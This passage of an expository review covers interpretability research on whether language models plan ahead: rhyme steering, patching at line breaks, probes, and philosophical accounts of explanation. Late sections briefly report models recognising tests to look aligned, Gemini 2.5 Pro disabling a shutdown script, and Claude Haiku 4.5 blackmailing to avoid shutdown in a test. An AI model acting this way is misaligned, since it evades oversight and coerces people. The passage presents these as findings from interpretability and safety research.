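Hanna and Ameisen used rhyme as a longer-range test, because a rhyme may be ten words away, while an article comes right before its noun. They had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 first lines. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels also counted.

Their circuits looked quite different from Claude's. One couplet began "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and the model answered "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It seems to have started the second line with little planning. Towards the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending activated and made the model attend back to "stayed". This brought in the "-ayed" sound, which made "laid" more likely. When the researchers boosted the line-ending features too soon, the larger models rhymed more than two words early and sometimes kept rhyming,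 as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

To test for forward planning, the researchers changed the features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those from a couplet with a different rhyme by 7. The larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, since they rhymed only about 60% of the time without the change.

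Testing for backward planning is harder, because the words of the line may change without fitting the new rhyme any better. Suppose steering towards "-ight" turns the line about shadows into "Hope flickers in the fading light". If the model chose the earlier words to lead to "light", then "Hope flickers in the fading" should be easier to finish with an "-ight" word than "Hope flickers where the shadows". Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and steered lines and had the model fill it in while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both. In the larger models, steering had changed the line more than random sampling would, but the new words did not make the line easier to finish with the new rhyme.

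The researchers also removed the steering and gave the model the steered line. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with almost 100% when it had the original line. They had used only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully, which inflates the second figure, so the gap may overstate how much better the original words suited the original rhyme.

The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. A few circuits contained features for a specific word, such as "night", that became active shortly before the word appeared. The researchers boosted these features while the models continued simple children's stories. One sentence, in which a girl saw a cat and started to follow it, became "She saw a cat in the night". The phrase "in the" made "night" fit, as "recurring" did for "dream" in another story. But even in the largest model, only about 10%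 of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had wording adapted to it.

### Patching the line break in three model families

Hanna and Ameisen studied only Qwen-3 models. Ma and Rui compared that family with Gemma-3 and Llama-3, testing models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at the following words. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so probes don't find this kind of signal in all text.

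For the patching test, they wrote five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line. One pair contrasted "She felt a sudden sense of fright" with the same line ending in "fear". They took activations from the second prompt, inserted them into a run on the first, and checked whether the model now rhymed with "fear". In one successful case the second line became "and hoped that someone would appear". Each pair supplied 20 samples. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they patched every layer at one position:

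| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3-27B, patching a single early layer changed the rhyme when the patch was at the last word, but not when it was at the line break. This reversed around layer 30, and at layer 33 a patch at the line break redirected 63% of the rhymes (95% interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

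Inserting zeros or activations from an unrelated sentence at the last word produced almost none of the new rhymes, so disruption alone doesn't explain them. Ma and Rui repeated the experiment with steering vectors computed from 1,000 prompts. Among the three largest models, again only Gemma-3-27B responded to steering at the line break, which this time changed 85% to 95% of its rhymes.

They then looked for the parts of the network that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. An attention layer has many heads that move information separately. Replacing any one head's output at the line break had no measurable effect. When they replaced the outputs of five heads at once, choosing those that attended most strongly from the line break to the last word, 46% of the rhymes were redirected.

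In a more precise version of the test, Ma and Rui first ran the "fright" prompt with only its last word patched to "fear" and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. Then they ran the unaltered "fright" prompt and inserted only those outputs. This changed 57% of the rhymes, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did the perceptrons. The 90% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only five prompt pairs, and the same heads may not handle every rhyme.

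### Steering in 23 models

*What's the plan?*, by Maar and colleagues, reports implicit planning in every model it covers, including the smallest, which has 1 billion parameters. They computed steering vectors between ten families of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", using 85 first lines for each family. They then added a steering vector at a single token with a strength of 1.5 and generated 50 versions of the second line for each of 20 new first lines.

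When steered at the layer and position that worked best for each model, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the right one without steering. All the models responded to steering at the last word of the first line, but only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B responded strongly at the line break.

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a first line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the earlier words in such lines make the rhyme more likely, Maar and colleagues hid the first line and had the models fill in the last word of the second. Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. For lines written under steering, the models chose words from the new family at close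 to the same rate. The topic of the first line can't explain the result for steered lines, because the model wrote them from the same first lines as the unsteered ones.

In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads account for much of this effect. They attend to the last word of the first line and the line break throughout the second line, but usually have an effect only near the end of the second line. In four couplets, inserting these heads' steered outputs into an unsteered run reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word.

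Maar and colleagues also found an effect on articles. They took pairs of answers such as "an elephant" and "a whale" and steered the model at the end of the question. In all 23 models, this shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in the expected direction before the noun appeared. The steering vector could have done this by changing only the article, so a smaller experiment with Gemma3 27B is more informative. One question asked how many of 7 keys remained after 4 were lost. Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" instead of "are" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the answer themselves, without steering, the model never continued with "1". So at least for this question, the vector must have changed the number as well as the verb. But this was one of the most responsive questions, and steering rarely changed the number on others.

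A model may plan only the sound of a rhyme, not the specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "light" rather than "night", or the reverse, steering changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. This effect was weaker than the effect on rhyme families, and very different from Claude's response to "rabbit".

### Planning and improvising in Gemma-2-2B

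Nainani and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to look for planned words in Gemma-2-2B. They count a feature as planning only if it promotes a particular later word and suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the text.

Given the carrot line, the instruction-tuned Gemma model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the criteria. The researchers found features for the sound of "grab it" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", but features for "habit" affected the text only at the last word, so Gemma apparently improvised the rhyme, whereas Claude had planned it.

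The same model did plan in some programming tasks. One program had to sort exam marks by the second item in each entry, which required an instruction containing the index 1. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma before that instruction. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma. It never wrote the "1", and the program failed its test. The comma depended on the later "1", just as "an" depended on "accountant".

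The method was inconclusive on 36 of the 60 tasks. In some, the later token already occurred in the prompt, so the model may have been copying it rather than planning it. In others, suppressing a feature produced nonsense, such as a program that turned into repetitions of "the". The token the researchers were trying to suppress disappeared, but so did everything else, so they didn't count this as planning.

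### Why the results seem to disagree

These groups apply different standards for planning, as the table shows.

| Work | Where the researchers made the change | What they required of the words in between | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Line break | Change to suit the new ending, shown in examples | Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some rhymes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | Make the new rhyme easier to reach | Qwen-3 plans couplets forwards, with little sign of backward planning |
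| Ma and Rui | Last word and line break, separately | Nothing | Only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break |
| Maar and colleagues | Best position for each model | Lead to the rhyme more often than chance | All 23 models plan |
| Nainani and colleagues | Wherever a suitable feature was active | At least one word changes | Gemma-2-2B improvises the carrot couplet but plans some programs |

Ma and Rui's measurements largely agree with those of Maar and colleagues. Both groups found that steering or patching the last word usually works, and that Gemma-3-27B also responds at the line break. Gemma2 9B, the other model that responded there, was not in Ma and Rui's study. The two groups disagree mostly about whether an effect at the last word counts as planning.

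There is good reason to doubt that Ma and Rui's successful patches show planning. In four of the five they print, they replaced the last word's activation in layer 0, 1 or 2. An activation this early in the network probably represents little more than the word itself, so replacing it is almost the same as editing the prompt. Any model that can rhyme will then rhyme with the new word, even if it only attends to the first line when it generates the rhyming word. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) describes an attention head in Llama-3.2-1B that promotes information about sounds during rhyming tasks. A head of this kind could supply a rhyme without any plan.

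An intervention that changes the last word is therefore better evidence of planning if it also changes the words before it. Maar and colleagues found such changes, so their results can't be explained only by the model looking back when it reaches the rhyme. But many of the changes may come late in the line. A model that looks back two words before the end can still write "a golden" to prepare for "light". That is planning, but over a much shorter distance than when Claude chose "rabbit" before the line began.

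The results on the words in between conflict more directly, because both Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models. Differences between their tests may explain the conflict. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so only the words of the second line could point to the rhyme, and they counted even a small advantage over chance. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in view and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme. This may have been enough for the model to produce the rhyme without a line that led up to it, which would have made a modest benefit from the words in between hard to detect.

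Their steering methods also differed. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the features that their search identified as rhyme features, and they say the search missed some. A vector averaged over dozens of lines includes whatever distinguishes two rhymes, identified or not. The hidden-line test is worth running on the lines from Hanna and Ameisen's experiment, to see whether the steering method or the scoring method explains the different results.

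These experiments support short-range planning in many open models, especially the larger ones. The evidence that a model chooses a particular word at a line break and writes the whole line towards it comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Studies of other kinds of text also suggest that models plan only a short way ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes planning within written reasoning as myopic, and Yan and colleagues found that numbers in a list became much harder to decode the further ahead they were. These studies don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do, because most of the open models tested have 32 billion parameters or fewer and several abilities grew with size.

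### Strength, samples and backup routes

The strength of an intervention can hide a plan or make one seem to exist. If the intervention is too weak, the original rhyme survives even if the model planned it. If it is too strong, the model writes the injected word wherever it can, or writes nothing else. Hanna and Ameisen chose their multipliers of −3 and 7 by trying different values. A negative multiplier does more than remove a feature, because it gives the feature a value that the transcoder never produces on real text. An inspector should report results for a range of strengths, along with the share of outputs that still make sense and the effect of equally strong changes to random features.

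Small samples are another problem. Ma and Rui's 100 generations per condition come from five prompt pairs, and more samples from the same pairs would not show whether the result holds for other rhymes. Maar and colleagues used far more lines, but they chose the best layer and position for each model, which tends to raise the figures. Lindsey and colleagues say that they selected successful examples, so their study shows that Claude can plan in this way but not how often it does.

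Transcoders and sparse autoencoders may miss plans, and they also add other uncertainty. Nainani and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B with autoencoders trained on the original model, and some of the autoencoders' features responded to several unrelated words. Lindsey and colleagues changed activations with a technique that holds the earlier layers at their altered values, which guarantees that some effects inside the network match the circuit. They therefore give most weight to changes in the text.

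A successful patch does not show whether the model normally reads the information at that position. Ma and Rui note that in Gemma-3-27B, the line break might affect the rhyme only when someone patches in a different rhyme there. Maar and colleagues instead blocked the same model from attending to the last word, the line break, or both. It could no longer rhyme well when both were blocked. With access to either one, it still rhymed and planned well, though its lines led up to their rhymes best when it had access to both.

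Gemma-3-27B therefore has more than one route to the rhyme. An inspector would have concluded that the line break hardly mattered if she had blocked only that route, or that it determines most of the rhymes if she had only patched it. When a model has such backups, she needs to block the possible routes separately and together to find out which ones the text depends on.

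## Judging whether a plan explains the text

Patching and blocking can show that a line of verse depends on what the model computed at the line break. Whether the plan then explains the line depends partly on what researchers expect from an explanation, and their expectations differ. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping plausibility and faithfulness apart. They added that faithfulness comes in degrees, so an explanation can be faithful enough for one purpose and not for another. They also argued that people's opinions of an explanation can't measure its faithfulness, because someone who doesn't know how the model works can only judge how convincing the explanation sounds.

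### Plans that explain by design

People who build a plan into a generator can argue that the plan explains the text because the program computes the text from it. Rudin (2019) argued more generally, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that developers should use models whose workings people can follow instead of adding explanations to opaque models afterwards. The workings of such a model are its explanation. Wiseman and colleagues' generator of restaurant descriptions comes fairly close to this, since it follows a template that the user can pick.

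The trouble is that a program can compute something from an input without depending on it. In the anchor-word model, the decoder receives the title $t$ and the plan $z$ and gives each story $x$ a probability. If the plan has collapsed, the decoder may behave like this for any two plans $z$ and $z'$:

$$p_\theta(x \mid t, z) = p_\theta(x \mid t, z')$$

A diagram of this model would have the same arrow from plan to story as a diagram of one whose plan works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise researchers to test a claim that a model is interpretable by design as they would any other claim about faithfulness.

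A designer can reply that some designs rule out this failure. The copying decoder, for example, has to use every anchor word, however badly training goes. But a design guarantees only what the program forces to happen. In this case, it guarantees that a certain word appears in a certain sentence, but not what the word means there.

### Explanation by intervention

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argued that an explanation should let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. On this view, a plan explains some feature $y$ of the text if there are two plans, $z$ and $z'$, for which

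$$P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(z)) \neq P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(z'))$$

The "do" means that someone sets the plan instead of letting the model produce it. In the invented example of Ana's mill, floods almost vanished from the stories when the inspector changed "flood" to "fire" in the plan. The plan therefore explains the flood, whether or not it sounds like a good reason for one.

Woodward's account also requires that the intervention affect the text only through the plan. This is hard to achieve when intervening on activations, because patches and strong steering vectors often change more than the plan.

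Even well-designed experiments can mislead an inspector who runs enough of them. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions, because the analysis had not corrected for the number of spots tested. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn of similar false findings in neural networks, where even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An inspector who patches 60 layers at two positions runs 120 tests, and about six of them will pass the usual 5% threshold even if no patch has a real effect.

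Méloux and colleagues recommend testing an explanation against a specific alternative and reporting the uncertainty. For a couplet, the obvious alternative is that the model attends to the first line when it reaches the rhyme. If it does only that, patching the line break should change nothing. In Gemma-3-27B, however, the patch redirected many of the rhymes in all five prompt pairs, which this alternative doesn't explain. An untrained copy of the model would be another good control, since it can't have learned to plan.

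Backup routes cause the opposite error. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) list self-repair as one reason causal interventions don't give clean information. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may take over its work. Philosophers illustrate the problem with two marksmen, the second of whom would have fired if the first had missed. The first marksman killed the victim, even though the victim would have died anyway. Similarly, a plan may have produced a rhyme even if the model would have reached the same rhyme without it.

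Blocking the routes together, as Maar and colleagues did, solves this only if the inspector knows all the routes. If she doesn't, failing to change the text is weaker evidence than changing it, and she should report only that the particular intervention failed.

### Plans that only forecast the text

A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because the drop in air pressure causes both. Philosophers have long used this example against the view, associated with Carl Hempel, that an explanation and a prediction have the same logical form. Sceptics about decoded plans similarly argue that a probe that recovers the coming rhyme lets us predict the line, but may be detecting a by-product of whatever produces the rhyme.

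Ma and Rui call a representation "planning-compatible" if a probe decodes the rhyme there much better than at other positions, and reserve "causally active planning site" for a place where replacing the activation redirects the rhyme. In every Gemma-3 model they tested, a probe at the line break did better than one at the next token. At the best layer, the gap grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. Yet in the 12-billion-parameter model, replacing the activation at the line break redirected none of the rhymes. They suggest that a line break that attends strongly to the rhyming word will pick up information about the rhyme even if nothing later uses it.

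*Planning or Improvisation?* reports a similar case in the small model Gemma 2 2B. The researchers used pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third. In every layer, they replaced the activations at the line break with those from the other poem, so the patch could carry almost nothing except the difference in rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the patch, which could easily be chance. The model rhymed only 20% to 42% of the time on such poems, which limits the possible effect, but even at the lower rate, about 250 lines would have taken the new rhyme if the line break had fully controlled it. The patch had no clear effect even though the activation at the line break contained information about the word that ended the third line.

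This null result is more informative than a failure to steer with features, because a patch doesn't depend on finding the right feature first.

Contrary to the sceptics' view, some decoded signals are much easier to explain as plans than as by-products. *What's the plan?* describes a feature in Gemma2 9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, when a rhyme is due, but not after the second, when the couplet is complete. Both line breaks follow an "-ight" word, so simple copying from the previous word should have activated the feature at both. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't distinguish "-ight" couplets from others at the line break. The steering results fit this difference, as steering at that position works in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama.

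The steering results seem to be what makes the pattern convincing. A well-placed signal is a good reason to run an intervention, but until someone runs it, it is safer to call the signal a "forecast".

### Which question the plan answers

A "why" question usually has a hidden contrast. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel showed this in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied that that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocery shops. In a 1990 article, Peter Lipton proposed explaining why one thing happened rather than another by finding a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second.

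Claude's line about the starving rabbit raises at least three such questions. The first is why the line ended in "rabbit" rather than "habit". The representation of "rabbit" at the line break explains this, because suppressing it produced "habit". The second is why the model planned "rabbit" at all. The first line, with its carrot and its "grab it", has to explain that. The third is why the rabbit was "starving" rather than "hungry". The planned word doesn't explain this choice, since both adjectives lead to it equally well.

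Even when a plan passes every causal test, we may not know where it came from or how the model chose the words that carry it out. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why the second gap is large: a model has to learn both to plan a word and to write towards it in each kind of context. Someone who finds that a model represents "accountant" before it writes the article "an" has found one step of the process and still has to trace the others.

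This standard may be too strict, since a cracked rail explains a derailment even if nobody knows how the rail cracked. David Lewis argued in 1986 that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, and on that view a partial explanation counts as an explanation. But we still need to say what the plan explains. If a user asks why the model wrote about a flood, "because the plan contained one" explains why the story had a flood rather than a fire. A user who lives by a river may want to know whether the model used that fact, which this answer leaves out. Someone investigating harm will often want to know why the model formed the plan, because she could then predict when the model is likely to form it again.

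### Readings that are good enough for a job

Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team take a more practical view. They report that the team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for a goal involving future ones. They count the discovery of implicit planning among the field's successes and argue that such successes came from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding".

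The main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had only a rough idea of how the model recognised tests, but that was enough to show that the original score overstated how well the model behaved.

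In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The explanation was plausible from the reasoning alone, but it became more credible when changing the prompt had the predicted effect. Woodward's account would require much the same test.

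Anthropic's team, which found the planned rabbit, has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's long-term aim used to be a full understanding of the mechanisms inside networks, but that it now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at several levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes methods that read activations more urgent. Another is the growing number of incidents that need investigating. According to Lindsey, investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of the context drove its decision. These questions are about something like a plan and the reason for it.

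Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, can help even when their descriptions are imperfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The researchers could check the fault directly in the data, so they needed the descriptions only to show them where to look.

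*Balancing rigor and utility* broadly supports the DeepMind team's shift but warns that the more people optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the goal behind it. Nanda and colleagues concede this, noting that a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more sharply that the measurable goal ends up displacing understanding. It criticises natural language autoencoders in particular, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and because the tool may invent the thoughts that people want to monitor. A reader commenting on the DeepMind post adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful.

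The team's answer is to keep looking for flaws in its proxy tasks and to replace any that no longer track the goal. It also allows exploratory work, as long as researchers eventually test their idea objectively, even if only by predicting the effect of an intervention. This is a reasonable standard for whether a reading of a latent plan is useful, but not for whether it explains the text. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against judging faithfulness by how well people perform with an explanation, since a convincing but false one can also raise performance. A monitor that has worked on one model can also stop working after further training, as the monitors of Google's small training run would have done when its hacks went silent. It would be useful to know that a reading caught 80 of 100 bad plans in last month's model, but that wouldn't explain why the model formed any of them.

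### What a label leaves out

All five answers so far assume that the inspector has described the plan correctly. People usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, but those texts show when the feature is active, not what it does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give an example of two features in a Claude model that look almost the same and, by the usual evidence, both mean "green". Both are active when someone asks the model for the colour of grass in one word, but suppressing one changes the answer to "Red" while suppressing the other has no effect.

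The first feature leads to features for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green", while the second leads to features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. Goel and colleagues confirmed this by asking the model for the code for green. Suppressing the second feature now changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features in which only one affected the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and guessing would give 0.5. Given only the texts that activated each feature most, the model scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the features' connections to later ones improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words that each feature directly promotes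 improved it to 0.355. The researchers deliberately chose features that looked alike, so the test doesn't measure how often ordinary labels mislead. The scores are also rough because there were only ten groups, and the researchers present the work as preliminary.

The same thing can happen with plans. In a test where an AI assistant could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, several features of Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to be about desperation. Boosting one made the model blackmail, but boosting the others did not. The first feature's connections suggested acting on desperation, while the other features' connections suggested discussing it. Someone who labelled all of these features "desperation" would have had the right topic but, in most cases, the wrong idea of what the feature did. Likewise, a feature labelled "flood" at the start of a story could lead to a flood, a character's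 fear of one, or more words about water.

Longer descriptions don't remove the problem. Training these tools starts from guesses about activations written by Claude. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* changed those guesses and applied the resulting tools to Qwen2.5-7B. The tools were fairly robust to irrelevant statements in the guesses. But when the guesses were entirely implausible, the tools reconstructed the activations nearly as accurately as normal ones, even though 99.3% of the statements in their descriptions were implausible. Accurate reconstruction therefore shows only that the second model can recover the activation from the description, not that the description is true.

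One argument for labels is that people wouldn't inspect a plan without words for it, and that they can improve a label as they would any hypothesis. That is a good reason to name plans by what changes when someone alters them. The label "makes the model produce the word 'green'" is clumsier than "green", but an inspector can check whether it is true.

### What a plan may lose in words

Words may also be the wrong form for some plans, even when the descriptions are honest. In *PILOT*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared written and latent guidance for one language model, Qwen2.5-7B. To make the latent guidance, they had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, write strategy hints for problems that Qwen had failed to solve. They kept the hints that led to a correct solution and averaged Qwen's activations over the words of each hint into a vector. They trained a small added network to produce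 a similar vector from the problem alone, then trained it further to make correct solutions more likely. Qwen itself stayed frozen and received the vector at one layer, at an extra position after the problem.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The first three columns of figures are maths tests and the last two are programming tests.

| Guidance | MATH500 | AIMO | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
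|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.00 | 43.37 | 88.25 | 71.34 | 57.60 |
| Hint written by the stronger model | 72.60 | 43.37 | 89.31 | 73.29 | 54.00 |
| Trained to write its own hint first | 72.20 | 42.17 | 87.95 | 70.81 | 55.00 |
| Latent vector | 75.24 | 45.06 | 89.17 | 77.44 | 61.60 |

The latent vector did best on four of the five tests, and the stronger model's written hint was very slightly ahead on GSM8K. Some gaps are small in absolute terms. AIMO has only 83 problems, so the vector's lead there is one or two problems. On MBPP, the model did worse with either kind of written hint than with no hint.

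Zheng and colleagues suggest that text acts as a bottleneck. The model has to interpret the hint and then follow it while writing its solution, whereas the vector takes effect directly. If so, translating a plan into words to make it readable may lose part of what made it useful, and the translation would then leave out some of what affects the text.

The comparison doesn't quite establish this. The second stage of training rewarded vectors that led to correct solutions, so they may contain information that was never in the hints. The stronger model's written hints had no such training. The model that wrote its own hints did train on the same problems, but by adjusting its weights, which is a different task from learning to produce one vector.

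Another result casts doubt on how much of the benefit comes from planning. With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers also tried using the same learned vector on every problem. The model solved 43.2% of MATH500 without guidance, 47.7% with the fixed vector and 52.1% with vectors made for each problem. About half of the gain therefore came from a vector that contained no information about the particular problem. Perhaps it made the model work more carefully. The other half depended on the problem, but nobody has shown whether the problem-specific vectors encode a strategy or something simpler, such as the type of problem.

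A more direct test would be to translate a useful vector into words, turn the words back into a vector, and measure how much of the benefit remains. If most of it remains, the description includes what matters for the task. If it disappears, the description leaves out something that gives the plan its effect, and an inspector should not present it as the whole plan. Stories would need a separate test, because a hint about a maths problem has to convey a method, while a plot outline can be useful just by naming events.

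### Five plans judged

The table checks five plans against the first three claims, which are that a person can read the plan, that changes in the plan are associated with better text, and that the text depends on the plan. The contrast that the evidence covers determines what each plan explains.

| Plan | Readable | Changes go with better text | Text depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed anchor-word plan | Yes, but always the same word | No, since the plan never varies | No sign of it |
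| Working anchor-word plan | Yes, though some words mislead | No direct evidence | Guaranteed with the copying decoder, likely with the free one |
| Trained chapter plan | Mostly | Yes for prediction, weakly for readers | Yes, on average |
| Rhyme at the line break, Gemma-3-27B | With a probe | No evidence | Yes, for most rhymes |
| Rhyme at the line break, Llama-3.1-70B | With a probe | No evidence | Hardly at all |

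The collapsed plan doesn't explain any of the stories, because it is the same for all of them and so can't account for their differences.

With the copying decoder, the working anchor-word plan explains why the last sentence of "race" contains "won". It doesn't explain why Jill won, because "won" would also fit a sentence about her rival winning. With the free decoder, the only evidence is adherence to the plan, and the title alone could produce some of that. Before claiming that the plan explains even the choice of words, an inspector should replace "won" with "lost", keep the title, and compare the stories.

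A frozen writer predicts real chapters better with Gurung and Lapata's trained chapter plans than with untrained ones. The trained plans causally explain this average improvement, but it is small. Even in science fiction, the genre with the largest gain, they reduced the writer's uncertainty by only about 0.017 nats per token. If the perplexity was around 10, that is less than 1% of the total uncertainty of about 2.3 nats per token. Most of that uncertainty is about exact wording, which an outline doesn't determine, so this figure may understate the plan's effect on events. But without editing single items in the plan, nobody can say that it explains why Peter tells Carl about his son in a particular scene.

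In Gemma-3-27B, the activation at the line break explains why the second line rhymes with "fright" rather than "fear". The evidence for this contrast is good, although it comes from only five pairs of prompts. The explanation should cover the rhyme but not the choice of word, because Maar and colleagues could only partly shift the choice between "night" and "light". A fuller explanation would start with "fright", since the activation at the line break is an intermediate step between that word and the rhyme.

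For Llama-3.1-70B, a probe at the line break also decodes the coming rhyme, but patching there redirected almost none of the rhymes. The probe can predict the rhyme, but it would be wrong to explain the line by saying that the model had planned the rhyme by the line break. The evidence supports a simpler explanation, that the model rhymed with "fright" because the first line ended in "fright". Llama may still plan its rhymes at some other position, or across several positions at once, which patching only at the line break would not reveal.
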